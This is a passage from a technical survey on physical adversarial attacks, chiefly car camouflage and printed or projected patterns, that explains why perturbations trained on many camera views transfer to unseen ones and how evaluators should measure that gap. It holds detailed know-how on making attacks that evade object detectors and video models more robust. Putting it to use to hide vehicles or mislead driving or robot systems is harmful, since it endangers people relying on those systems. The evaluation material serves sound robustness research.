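Optimising a texture on a solid object requires a mesh and a differentiable renderer. An ordinary renderer assigns each pixel to a single triangle and treats each surface as either visible or hidden, so its output jumps at these boundaries and has no useful gradient there. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a renderer that smooths these jumps by blending colours across edges, treating occlusion as partial transparency, and interpolating between neighbouring texture points. For each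 training picture, they take the camera position and lighting from the driving simulator CARLA, render the car with the current texture, and paste it over the original car.

A simpler method can work if the shape and pose stay fixed and only the colours change. The image rendered from view $v$ is then $M_v x + b_v$, a linear function of the texture $x$. Athalye and colleagues modified a standard renderer to output which texture point each pixel came from, and used this mapping to compute the gradient.

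Both methods need measurements or a model of the object. Gaussian splatting instead builds the scene from ordinary photographs, and its renderer is differentiable by design. The attacker can use gradients to optimise the colours of the splats, but must then convert those colours into something printable.

### A full example: camouflage for a car

Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, used splatting to hide a car from object detectors. The target was Faster R-CNN, not a VLM. Their method, PGA, builds a splat scene from 200 to 300 images of the object, according to the paper's supplement. It renders the car from varied distances, elevations and azimuths, and uses a segmentation model to restrict the changes to the car. The optimiser minimises the detector's confidence in the correct class.

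Splats create a difficulty that meshes do not have. The direction-dependent colour that Hull and colleagues used in CLOAK also lets the optimiser produce a different pattern for each camera, and no printer can reproduce that. Lou and colleagues prevented it in two ways:

- **One colour change per splat.** They changed only the constant part of each splat's colour and froze the parts that vary with direction. This leaves three values per splat to optimise, one for each colour channel.
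- **Splats on the surface.** Some splats lie inside the object, where others cover them from one side but not from another. Lou and colleagues added terms to the reconstruction that align the splats with the surface.

PGA optimises for one view at a time instead of averaging over all of them. It moves on as soon as the camouflage fools the detector from the current view, and it limits the number of steps spent on each. This avoids spending steps on views where the detector is already fooled, which can happen with a plain average. However, optimising for a later view may undo part of the progress made on an earlier one.

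The paper also describes PGA as a min-max method, in which the "max" step applies to the background rather than to viewpoints. Before each update of the camouflage, PGA adds faint noise to the background to help the detector find the car, so that the camouflage cannot rely on a particular background. The paper uses "EOT" to mean just the random changes of scale, contrast, brightness and noise applied on top of the rendered views. Adding these changes lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision only from 5.5% to 3.6%, which is weak evidence about the value of using many viewpoints.

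Lou and colleagues tested the camouflage in CARLA from 36 azimuths, five elevations and four distances, in sunny and cloudy weather. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision at each elevation. A lower score means a stronger attack. RAUCA, an earlier method that uses a mesh renderer, was the strongest competitor.

| Camera elevation | Unaltered car | RAUCA | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 91.3% | 46.4% | 21.0% |
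| 30° | 87.0% | 43.7% | 4.6% |
| 40° | 88.0% | 46.7% | 4.1% |
| 50° | 78.7% | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| 60° | 65.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Measured as a drop from the unaltered car, the effect was largest at 40 degrees (84 points) and smallest at 60 (65 points). Detection fell to zero at 60 degrees, but the detector already struggled with the unaltered car from there. PGA left the most detections at 20 degrees, the tested elevation closest to that of a camera in another car. The test did not include lower elevations, so the results apply better to a drone or a camera on a pole than to a camera on a car in traffic.

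*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* supports the same conclusion. It also varied the camera angle during optimisation, and its attack weakened as the elevation fell from 67.5 to 22.5 degrees. This may be because a low camera captures little of the roof and bonnet, and so misses much of the pattern.

Distance mattered less. In sunny weather, Faster R-CNN's average precision stayed between 1.4% and 4.5% from 5 to 20 metres. For YOLOv5, which PGA had not used in the optimisation, it ranged from 39% to 53%, so changing the model weakened the attack far more than changing the distance did.

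The camouflage was somewhat less effective outside the simulator. Printed stickers covering a real car still cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 88.5% to 25.7% in drone footage. The training viewpoints also surrounded the car at many distances and angles, so these tests measure how well the attack works across its chosen range of views but do not separate seen views from unseen ones.

### Choosing the views

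A uniform grid, with fixed steps in azimuth, elevation and distance, is easy to describe and repeat, but its size grows quickly. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PGA, tested 18 azimuths, ten elevations, four distances and six kinds of weather, which makes 4,320 pictures per method. Fixed steps in degrees also crowd the camera positions together near the top, where the rings they form are smaller. In this test set, 40% of the pictures come from elevations of 60 degrees or higher, which cover only 13% of the hemisphere above the car. At 90 degrees, all 18 azimuths share one camera position and differ only in rotation. Averaging results over such a grid, or training on it, therefore gives a lot of weight to overhead views, where detectors are weak anyway.

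Random sampling leaves no fixed gaps, so a long optimisation covers every part of the range. A batch of 40 random azimuths has about a 10% chance of missing any given 20-degree sector, and two independent batches have about a 1% chance of both missing it. The designer still has to choose the range, and sampling elevation evenly in degrees overweights views near the top, as a grid does.

Views can also come from a camera path. Xia and colleagues took camera paths from recorded videos, so the patch's angle, size and visibility change together realistically. A hand may cover the patch just as it turns away, which independent sampling would rarely produce. Their method gives more weight to clips in which the patch looks small or is partly hidden. In a test on three models that predict the next action in kitchen videos, it changed 48.6% of initially correct predictions on the training clips and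 41.1% on new clips with new paths. A random texture changed 7.3% and 5.4%. An EOT patch changed 40.8% and 35.7%, but it used the same recorded paths, so the comparison doesn't show whether paths work better than independently sampled views.

Other schemes concentrate on hard views, those from which the attack still fails. Liang and colleagues sort the views in each batch by difficulty and process the hardest first. They subtract from each later gradient any component that repeats or opposes the earlier ones, then average the results, so that where the gradients from two views conflict over part of the texture, the update follows the harder view.

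*R-PGA* changes how often each view appears. It keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, based on a running average of the detector's confidence, and draws combination $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

A small temperature $\tau$ concentrates the sampling on the hardest cases, and a large one makes it nearly uniform. All scores start high, so the optimiser samples untried combinations early. The paper proves that this sampling follows the gradient of a smooth approximation of the worst-case loss, $\tau \log \sum_i \exp(L_i/\tau)$, where $L_i$ is the current loss. This holds exactly only if the scores equal the current losses, but the scores are running averages, which lag behind them.

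The method may also be closer to averaging than its worst-case description suggests. The experiments used a temperature of 1, so if each score is a confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest combination comes up at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. Even this mild preference seems to help. Mean average precision over six detectors was 6.8% with the full method and 9.7% without the preference.

*R-PGA* also found that three earlier EOT-based methods failed in similar regions of azimuth and elevation, even though their patterns differed. The paper attributes this to the car's shape and its uncamouflaged parts. If so, the object itself makes some views hard to attack, and extra sampling can help only to a limited extent. This also suggests that evaluators could find the views where one attack fails and expect other attacks to fail there too.

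### When the renderer is to blame

A perturbation may fail in a new view because the image differs from the training images in something other than viewpoint. The optimiser uses only the images its renderer produces, so if the test scene has different shadows, reflections or colours, the attack may weaken even from a viewpoint used in training.

Lighting provides the clearest evidence. *R-PGA* tested camouflage from several methods on a toy car, photographed from all around at two elevations. With Liang and colleagues' pattern, a detector's average precision was 23% in normal light, 64% in strong light and 82% in low light. For the unaltered car, it stayed near 91% in all three. The range of viewpoints was the same each time, so the light caused the difference. If a parked car had one side in the sun and the other in shade, an evaluator walking around it would see the attack work from some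 azimuths and fail from others, and could easily blame the viewpoint.

Splatting can introduce this problem during optimisation. An ordinary splat scene stores the light of the original photographs in the splats' colours, so the optimiser may alter the lighting along with the paint. *R-PGA* describes this as a cause of inconsistent patterns between views, including in PGA. It therefore stores the paint colour separately from the light and varies the light during training. Without this separation, the mean average precision over the six detectors was 12.6%, compared with 6.8% for the full method. This difference is larger than the one from favouring hard views.

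Switching renderers can affect a model even without an attack. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, found that switching from the simulator's own renderer to a differentiable one changed a robot model's internal features by 9% to 26% with a plain tablecloth.

To separate the effect of changing the viewpoint from that of changing the renderer, an evaluator needs to test seen and unseen views in both the training renderer and the test scene. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time from seen views and 85% from unseen views in the training renderer, but 60% and 55% respectively in the test scene. Changing the view lowers the success rate by 5 points, and changing the renderer lowers it by 30. An evaluator who compared only seen views in the training renderer with unseen views in the test scene would find a 35-point drop and could mistake it for a large viewpoint effect.

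The two effects are not always additive. A glossy surface may look much the same in both renderers from the front but, when viewed at a shallow angle, reflect the sky in only one. The renderer error then grows as the camera moves to the side, just as a true viewpoint effect would. Testing only the seen views in both renderers would miss this increase.

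## Why training on several views reaches views that were not used

An optimiser that averages over 40 viewpoints tries only a tiny share of the possible camera positions. Those viewpoints are a sample from a range, and the perturbation works from the rest of the range only to the extent that the sample resembles it. Similarly, a classifier trained on some photographs recognises new ones only to the extent that they resemble its training set.

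With a single viewpoint, the optimiser cannot separate weaknesses specific to the object from those specific to one picture of it. A mug's handle may line up with the encoder's grid, or its rim may catch the light. A perturbation that depends on either accident can raise the loss as much as one that disguises the mug's overall shape. The handle and rim look different from a second viewpoint. When the loss is averaged over both pictures, a feature that helps in only one counts half as much as a feature that helps equally in both.

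### A model with one shared direction

A toy model shows how this plays out. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $h_j$ be the gradient from viewpoint $j$, already traced back to the surface texture, and suppose that

$$h_j = a\,u + b\,e_j$$

Here $u$ is a texture change that raises the loss from every viewpoint, and $e_j$ is one that raises it only from viewpoint $j$. All these directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The strengths of $u$ and $e_j$ are $a$ and $b$. The budget fixes the length of the perturbation $\delta$ at one, and its effect from viewpoint $j$ is $h_j \cdot \delta$.

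Averaging $K$ gradients leaves the shared part at $a$ but shrinks each specific part to $b/K$. By Pythagoras, the average has length $\sqrt{a^2 + K(b/K)^2} = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2/K}$. The best perturbation points along this average, so its effects are

$$E_{\text{seen}} = \sqrt{a^2 + \frac{b^2}{K}}, \qquad E_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/K}}$$

The second effect is smaller because an unseen view responds only to the shared part of the perturbation. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the numbers are:

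| Views used | Effect on seen views | Effect on unseen views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

As training views are added, the effect on seen views falls towards $a$ and the effect on unseen views rises towards it, so the gap closes. An evaluator who looked only at seen views could conclude that adding views had weakened the attack.

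If $a$ is zero, the views have nothing in common. The effect on seen views is then $b/\sqrt{K}$, and the effect on unseen views is zero no matter how many views are used in training.

The model also relates the number of views needed to a quantity that researchers can measure. Dividing the two effects gives

$$\frac{E_{\text{unseen}}}{E_{\text{seen}}} = \frac{K}{K + b^2/a^2}$$

In the example, a perturbation trained on 4 views has half as much effect on unseen views as on seen ones, and one trained on 36 views has 90% as much. The cosine similarity between the gradients of two views is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.2 here. If it were 0.02, reaching half would take 49 views. A perturbation can therefore still transfer to new views when the gradients are weakly related, but this takes more training views. This is relevant to robots because gradients for different cameras were nearly orthogonal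 in the RefCloth experiments.

### Evidence for shared directions

Real networks seem to have something like $u$. The evidence comes from universal perturbations, which are single noise patterns that fool a model on many different photographs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that a universal pattern can be far smaller than random noise that does the same harm. The two would have to be about the same size if the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model's answer changes, ran in unrelated directions near different photographs. The paper suggests that a subspace with few dimensions contains most of the directions that lead straight across the boundary.

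*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that universal perturbations lie along shared directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly for most images. Such directions are rare, since the boundary is nearly flat along random ones. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also reports that most of a universal perturbation's energy lies in these shared directions.

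*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that earlier proofs guaranteed a universal perturbation only within a subspace aligned with the model's gradients, and it proves results under a more flexible condition. Proofs that such a perturbation exists do not establish how many samples an optimiser needs to find it.

### What happens when researchers add views

Han, Deng and Huang (2026) ran the cleanest test of how the number of training views affects success from new ones. In *VIPA*, they used a projector to shine faint patterns of light onto real objects and mislead three image classifiers. They optimised each pattern in a simulation of the scene, using between 1 and 18 viewpoints, then projected it and photographed the object from 20 new positions. The table gives the success rates from those positions, averaged over three scenes.

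| Views used | Any wrong answer | A chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The chosen-answer column is the better evidence because the other column counts every answer that differs from the object's usual label, including mistakes the classifier might have made from that position anyway. Part of the increase may come from stronger patterns, as the visible colour change grew by 12% to 14% between 1 and 18 views, but that seems too little to explain a fivefold rise in how often the classifier gave the chosen answer. The table has no figures for seen views, so it doesn't show how much the gap between seen and unseen views closed.

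Another of their results also fits the sampling argument, though less obviously. In tests on five other scenes, a pattern computed for all three classifiers together fooled them in 74.9% of cases from new viewpoints. Patterns computed for one classifier at a time, and tested only on that classifier, succeeded in 67.1% of cases, although one would expect specialised patterns to do better. A plausible explanation is that having to fool several classifiers removes some of the same accidental features as having to work from several viewpoints.

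Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, varied the width of the range of camera angles as well as the number of views. They slightly changed an object's shape, but not its colour, to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They trained the shape on 5, 10 or 15 horizontal camera angles and tested it on 20 new angles from the same range.

| Views used | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
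|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Training on more views raised the attack's success rate in every range, and widening the range lowered it for every number of views. The average spacing between views explains most of this pattern. With fifteen views in a 15-degree range, spaced one degree apart on average, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. With five views in a 60-degree range, spaced 12 degrees apart on average, it succeeded 28% of the time. Across all nine results, the success rate falls as the average spacing grows, with two small exceptions.

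The toy model is too simple here. It treats any two views as equally unrelated, so the spacing between them would make no difference. In reality, neighbouring views share a lot that distant ones don't, and a dense sample helps partly because every test view has a close neighbour in it. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing adversarial textures in simulated scenes, also found that success fell as a texture had to cover a wider range of angles and distances.

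*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) targets models closer to VLMs, agents that follow written directions through a simulated building. Optimising an object's texture over three consecutive viewpoints on the agent's route instead of one raised the attack's success on test cases nearly fourfold. The test cases had new instructions as well as new views, so the gain does not measure transfer to new views alone.

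### How many views are enough

Nobody seems to have established how many camera views are generally needed in training for a perturbation to work from unseen ones. Universal perturbations are a rough comparison, because researchers have often varied how many photographs they use to compute one.

A standard set has 10,000 photographs, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) treats 500 as a limited one. Several results suggest that 500 can go a long way:

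- *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) fooled three older networks on about 90% of images with a pattern computed from 500, close to its result with 10,000. Beyond a certain number, more images stopped helping.
- *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) combined noise with a slight warping of the picture. A perturbation computed from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 60% of 50,000 others, and one computed from 1,000 reached about 80%.
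- *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the number of images made little difference on ResNet-50, even when it was as low as 100.

Smaller samples do not always work so well. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), a network trained on 50 small photographs in ten classes produced patterns that fooled the target model on only 17.1% of new photographs. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) found that the attack succeeded much more often once there were more training images than classes. All these experiments differ in method, network and budget, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

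Views of one object should need fewer samples, since they show the same thing and usually have the same correct answer. The projector and shape experiments are consistent with this, as both got useful results from fewer than 20 views. But neither reached a plateau. Going from 12 to 18 views still raised the projector attack's chosen-answer success by 12.6 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore not conclude from a weak attack built on five views that the model is safe from one built on fifty.

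### When the argument fails

The sampling argument applies only to the range of views that was sampled. Xiao and colleagues drew their test angles from the training range, and Han and colleagues had to stay in front of the object because a projector cannot light its far side. A direction that all frontal views share may have no effect from behind, where the camera sees different texture. Adding more frontal views would then make $E_{\text{unseen}}$ approach $a$ for other frontal views but leave it at zero for the back.

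Training views can also be too alike to add much. If 16 viewpoints consist of four groups of four near-identical ones, the members of a group share the same $e_j$, and the toy model gives the same result as for 4 views, an effect of 1.41 on seen views and 0.71 on new views outside the groups. Liang and colleagues call the gradients of such similar viewpoints redundant. Testing on a new view that falls within one of the groups would also give 1.41, wrongly suggesting that the perturbation loses nothing on unseen views. This can happen with consecutive video frames, since a camera may move only a few millimetres between them.

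A small perturbation budget may produce too little effect on each view when training covers many views. Suppose the model's answer changes only when the effect exceeds 1.3. With one or four training views, the toy perturbation fools the model from the seen views but not from new ones. With 16, it fools the model from no view, because the effect on seen views has dropped to 1.12. Doubling the budget doubles the effect to 2.24 on seen views and 1.79 on new ones, so the attack works from both. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reported a similar limit with photographs. At a budget where perturbations made for single images fooled the model every time, universal ones fooled it on only a fraction of the images used to compute them.

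The shared direction may sometimes be too weak to be useful. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, a model that reconstructs a 3D scene from several pictures at once. They found universal noise ineffective and argue that one fixed pattern cannot adapt to the varied geometry of the scenes. They instead use a network that computes different noise for each picture. This requires altering the image files, so it would not work for an attacker who has to print one pattern and leave it on an object. The failure of universal noise may not carry over to CLIP, because VGGT compares the pictures with each other and an ordinary classifier does not.

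Finally, gradients from different views can conflict, as in the earlier example of a spot of texture that helps the attack from the front and hurts it from the side. The toy model doesn't include such conflicts because the similarity between two of its views is never negative.

### Why coarser patterns overfit less

Fine detail is more likely than coarse detail to depend on a particular view. This follows partly from the blurring described earlier, but small shifts matter too. If a repeating pattern moves sideways by $s$ pixels relative to where the model is sensitive to it, its effect changes by a factor of

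$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi s}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of pixels per repeat. A shift of 1.5 pixels gives a factor of $-1$ for detail that repeats every 3 pixels, so the pattern now works against the attack. Detail that repeats every 24 pixels keeps 92% of its effect. Even a slight camera movement can cause a shift of 1.5 pixels, so fine detail mostly behaves like $e_j$ in the toy model and coarse detail more like $u$.

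Coarse patterns also give the optimiser fewer values to adjust. A colour texture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, but only 192 if every 8-by-8 block of pixels must have a single colour. With fewer values, the optimiser is much less able to fit the incidental details of each picture.

In the toy model, suppose smoothing cuts the specific part $b$ from 2 to 1 and the shared part $a$ only from 1 to 0.95. With four views, the effect on seen views falls from 1.41 to 1.07, but the effect on unseen views rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Too much smoothing also removes useful shared detail. If it leaves $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.5, the unseen effect drops to 0.55, below the original 0.71.

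Experiments with car camouflage show a similar rise and fall. Distant cameras produce scattered texture updates, so Liang and colleagues made the updates locally continuous by copying each updated point's gradient to its neighbours within a set radius. As the radius grew, the attack improved and then got worse. They compared this change with their method for removing conflicts between views. The table gives the detectors' average precision, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

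| Method | YOLOv3, used in the optimisation | Faster R-CNN, not used |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 11.8% | 41.0% |
| Conflicts removed | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gradients copied to neighbours | 3.5% | 18.3% |
| Both | 2.2% | 14.6% |

Copying gradients helped more than removing conflicts on both detectors. The gain could come from smoothness or from updating parts of the texture that would otherwise keep their old colours, since copying does both. The test also does not separate seen views from unseen ones, because the training images covered a wide range of angles and distances.

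Many attacks include a smoothness term to improve the perturbation's appearance. Xiao and colleagues used one to keep the altered shape realistic, and *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* used one to make its texture look natural. Any improvement at unseen viewpoints would be a side effect. This is slightly bad for defenders, because the change that makes a pattern less conspicuous may also make it more effective when the camera moves.

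### Finding common ground before causing errors

The most direct evidence on gradient conflict comes from Xia and colleagues. They attack video models, which recognise or predict actions, and world models, which predict how a scene will develop. None of these is a VLM of the kind discussed here, though several are built around a vision transformer.

One study optimised a single flat texture over many clips and measured how similar the clips' gradients were and how much an update computed for one clip helped the others. It reports that the gradients disagreed substantially and that an update for one clip did little to help the others. Each clip had its own content as well as its own camera path, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to viewpoint alone.

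Their method, TARA, deals with this in two stages. The first, contrastive alignment, does not use the correct answers. Its loss is low when the model's internal representation of a perturbed clip is more similar to those of other perturbed clips than to that of its own original. The texture therefore pushes the representations of different clips towards a common region and away from those of the originals. Gradient agreement and shared benefit both rose after this stage. The second stage, refinement, lowers the probability of the correct answer for each clip.

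Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. The figures are attack success rates on the kitchen videos, averaged over three models. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Version of TARA | Training clips | New clips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without camera paths | 9.3% | 6.6% | 2.7 |
| Without alignment | 47.2% | 36.4% | 10.8 |
| Without refinement | 43.2% | 39.2% | 4.0 |
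| Complete | 48.6% | 41.1% | 7.5 |

Alignment adds 4.7 percentage points on new clips and 1.4 on training clips, while refinement adds 1.9 on new clips and 5.4 on training clips. In terms of the toy model, alignment seems to put more of the budget into $u$, and refinement more into the $e_j$. These figures are averages over three test sets. On AVT-B, the smallest, alignment lowered success on training clips, and its gain on new clips was a single clip out of 60.

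The version without camera paths did worst by far. Xia and colleagues optimised its texture at a fixed position in the centre of the picture, and on new clips it reached 6.6%, hardly better than the 5.4% for a random texture. This shows that a texture needs varied training conditions, but not which variation matters most, because fixing the texture in place removes changes of position, size, tilt and visibility all at once. The lack of position changes alone may explain much of the loss, since a shift of one pixel badly damaged the patterns on vision transformers described earlier.

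The comparison included another contrastive method, *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to hide cars from object detectors. It makes the representation of the camouflaged car more like that of the same scene without the car, and less like that of the original. On a printed model car, it fooled YOLOv3 75.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the next-best method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle the way texture blurs as camera distance changes.

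Xia and colleagues adapted PhyCamo to their flat texture and gave it the same camera paths. It reached 38.2% on training clips of the kitchen videos but only 24.3% on new ones, the largest drop of any method they tested. One possible reason is that PhyCamo compares each picture with its own reference, while TARA compares the clips with each other and so rewards agreement between them. The adaptation differs considerably from the original, so the result is weak evidence of how well PhyCamo hides cars.

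TARA also had an advantage on other tasks, with exceptions. In one task, the models had to name the action in short clips of people handling objects. TARA succeeded on 32.3% of training clips and 26.0% of new ones, EOT on 18.7% and 20.2%, and PhyCamo on 19.2% and 17.6%. For one of the three models, VideoMAE, TARA tied with an older method on new clips. EOT did slightly better on new clips than on training clips. Two sets of clips can differ in difficulty, so a small difference in success rates between them doesn't prove that a pattern generalises well.

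In a test on DiLA, a world model that generates future frames, TARA's texture raised the error in those frames to 3.7 times its normal level on training clips and 2.8 times on new clips. The strongest competing method raised it to 1.4 times on both sets of clips.

Xia and colleagues also printed the textures and filmed them on real objects. Against one of the models, V-JEPA2-L, attacks with the printed TARA texture succeeded 32.1% of the time on action prediction and 28.2% on action recognition. Digital versions pasted along recorded real-world paths succeeded 32.4% and 25.8% of the time. Pasting therefore predicted the printed results well here, unlike in Yuan and Zhang's tests at steep angles. Blur weakened the texture more than changes in brightness, noise or image compression did, so TARA still seems to depend partly on fine detail.

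### New content or a new camera path

A new clip differs from the training clips in what it shows and how the camera moves. To separate these effects, Xia and colleagues combined seen and unseen content with seen and unseen camera paths, using V-JEPA2-L and 74 clips for each combination. The unseen content and paths came from their own recordings. The "fixed position" column gives results for a texture optimised without camera paths.

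| Content and camera path | TARA | EOT | PhyCamo | Fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 40.5% | 32.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Seen content, unseen path | 31.5% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Unseen content, seen path | 43.2% | 32.4% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Both unseen | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

Changing the camera path affected TARA more than changing the content. On a new path, TARA lost 9.0 points with seen content and 14.4 with unseen content. New content raised its result by 2.7 points on the seen path and lowered it by 2.7 on the new path. EOT lost about as much as TARA from a new path, 8.1 points with seen content and 16.2 with unseen content, but new content on the new path also lowered its result by 8.1 points. Alignment may therefore help mainly with new content and do little to make the texture independent of the camera's movement. The table doesn't isolate the effect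 of alignment, because TARA and EOT also differ in other ways.

With 74 clips, each of the higher percentages is uncertain by about 10 or 11 points either way, so a 9-point drop could well be due to chance. The unseen clips also came from only 35 recordings, so they are not all independent. The larger drops for both methods suggest that new camera paths probably do reduce success, but it is unclear by how much. Two of TARA's figures, 31.5% and 28.8%, don't correspond to any whole number of clips out of 74, though they would fit 23 and 21 out of 73. Xia and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, and success on new kitchen clips varied by less than two points. This rules out a lucky optimisation run but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few clips.

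## How the gap between seen and unseen views is measured

In the toy model, two formulas gave the exact effects on seen and unseen views, but with a real model an evaluator has to estimate these effects from a limited set of pictures. The measured gap depends heavily on which pictures and baselines the evaluator chooses.

### From one success rate to a curve

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correct outputs that the perturbation makes wrong. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of adversarial patches on road signs, therefore count a sign only if the detector finds it without the patch. For a viewpoint $v$, let $c_i(v)$ be 1 if the model is right about object $i$ without the perturbation and 0 otherwise, and let $c'_i(v)$ be the same with the perturbation. Then

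$$\text{ASR}(v) = \frac{\sum_i c_i(v)\,\big(1 - c'_i(v)\big)}{\sum_i c_i(v)}$$

Averaging this over the set $S$ of seen views and the set $U$ of unseen views gives

$$A_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}\text{ASR}(v), \qquad A_U = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{v\in U}\text{ASR}(v)$$

The view gap is the difference $A_S - A_U$, and the ratio $A_U/A_S$ is the share of the effect that carries over to unseen views. An attack that falls from 90% on seen views to 70% on unseen views has the same 20-point gap as one that falls from 30% to 10%, but the first keeps 78% of its effect and the second only 33%. The ratio is unreliable for weak attacks, since a drop from 4% to 2% may be due to just a couple of images.

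An average over views also doesn't show where an attack works. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison of printed and pasted patches, pasting predicted a success rate 13 points too low for close frontal views and far too high for close oblique ones. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall prediction of 51.7% was fairly close to the real figure of 45.3%. Their own method, based on reconstructed scenes, came within a point of the overall figure but overestimated success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres. A curve of ASR against angle, at a stated distance, shows such errors.

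The lowest point of the curve, $\min_v \text{ASR}(v)$, is the attack's success rate from its weakest view. It shows whether the attack holds everywhere, though a defender may care more about the highest point. Both extremes are sensitive to chance. If an attack succeeds half the time from each of 20 views, and an evaluator takes ten pictures from each, there is about a two in three chance that at least one view will show a success rate of 20% or less.

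### Errors the model makes anyway

Because models also err from unusual angles without any attack, the evaluator needs a clean baseline from every view. Here is an invented example:

| | Seen view | Unseen view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the unaltered object | 5% | 30% | |
| Errors with the perturbation | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Increase in errors | 75 points | 35 points | 40 points |
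| ASR, if the perturbation corrects no errors | 79% | 50% | 29 points |

By raw error rate, the attack seems to lose little of its effect from the unseen view. After subtracting the errors the model makes without the attack, the loss is more than half. The loss in attack success rate (ASR) falls in between because ASR is calculated only over answers that were correct without the attack, and there are fewer of these from the unseen view. The raw rate is the right measure of how often a car will misread the sign, but the other two are better for judging how well the perturbation transfers.

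Yuan and Zhang report the increase in errors, which they call "attack gain", for attacks in which any wrong answer or missed object counts as success. For targeted attacks they report plain success rates, which makes sense because a model rarely gives one particular wrong answer by accident.

Attack gain can also be negative. One detector that Hingun and colleagues trained to resist patches missed 6.1% of unaltered signs but only 1.1% of signs with a small patch. Its ASR was 0.1%, which does not reflect this improvement because ASR does not count errors that the patch corrects. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to patches during training.

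Sometimes a model fails even without an attack. In *ALLUDE*, the detector completely missed the unaltered object in 14 of 100 simulated set-ups because of the weather or the camera's path. Robot policies have the same problem, and their performance on LIBERO-Plus drops sharply when the camera changes.

### What an unoptimised pattern does

Any sticker hides part of a sign, and any odd paintwork makes a car look less like the cars in the training data. To find out what the optimisation itself contributes, the evaluator has to put an unoptimised pattern in the same place and photograph it from the same view. If $E_{\text{opt}}(v)$ and $E_{\text{control}}(v)$ are the error rates with the two patterns, the net effect is

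$$N(v) = E_{\text{opt}}(v) - E_{\text{control}}(v)$$

In the example above, suppose a random pattern raises errors to 10% from the seen view and 50% from the unseen one. The adversarial pattern's net effects are then 70 and 15 points. A random pattern would have caused 20 points of the 35-point increase from the unseen view.

*ALLUDE* compared textures on a car in clear midday light, using the detector DETR. The table gives average precision, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Optimised" is *ALLUDE*'s own texture, and RAUCA is the earlier camouflage method mentioned above.

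| Camera | Unaltered | Random | Optimised | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed, frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Flying over | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Circling close by | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Circling farther out | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

With a fixed camera, the optimised texture clearly had an effect that random colours did not. With a moving camera, it lowered detection compared with the unaltered car, but the random texture lowered it at least as much on all three paths. Without the random texture for comparison, the drop would have looked like a result of the optimisation. RAUCA lowered detection more than the random texture did on every path. Lighting also matters, since at night the random texture alone reduced the score to zero for the fixed, raised camera.

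A good control should match the optimised pattern in size, colours, contrast and coarseness. Fine random noise would be too weak a control because it blurs to an even grey at a distance, where a coarse optimised pattern stays visible. The RefCloth experiments on robots use matched random patterns.

### Between the training views or beyond them

An unseen view can lie between two training views, which tests interpolation, or outside their range, which tests extrapolation. If a perturbation is optimised at azimuths of −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees, a test at 45 degrees measures interpolation and one at 75 degrees measures extrapolation. Both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view, but only the 45-degree view has training views on both sides.

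For cameras that also differ in elevation, the distance to the nearest training view is

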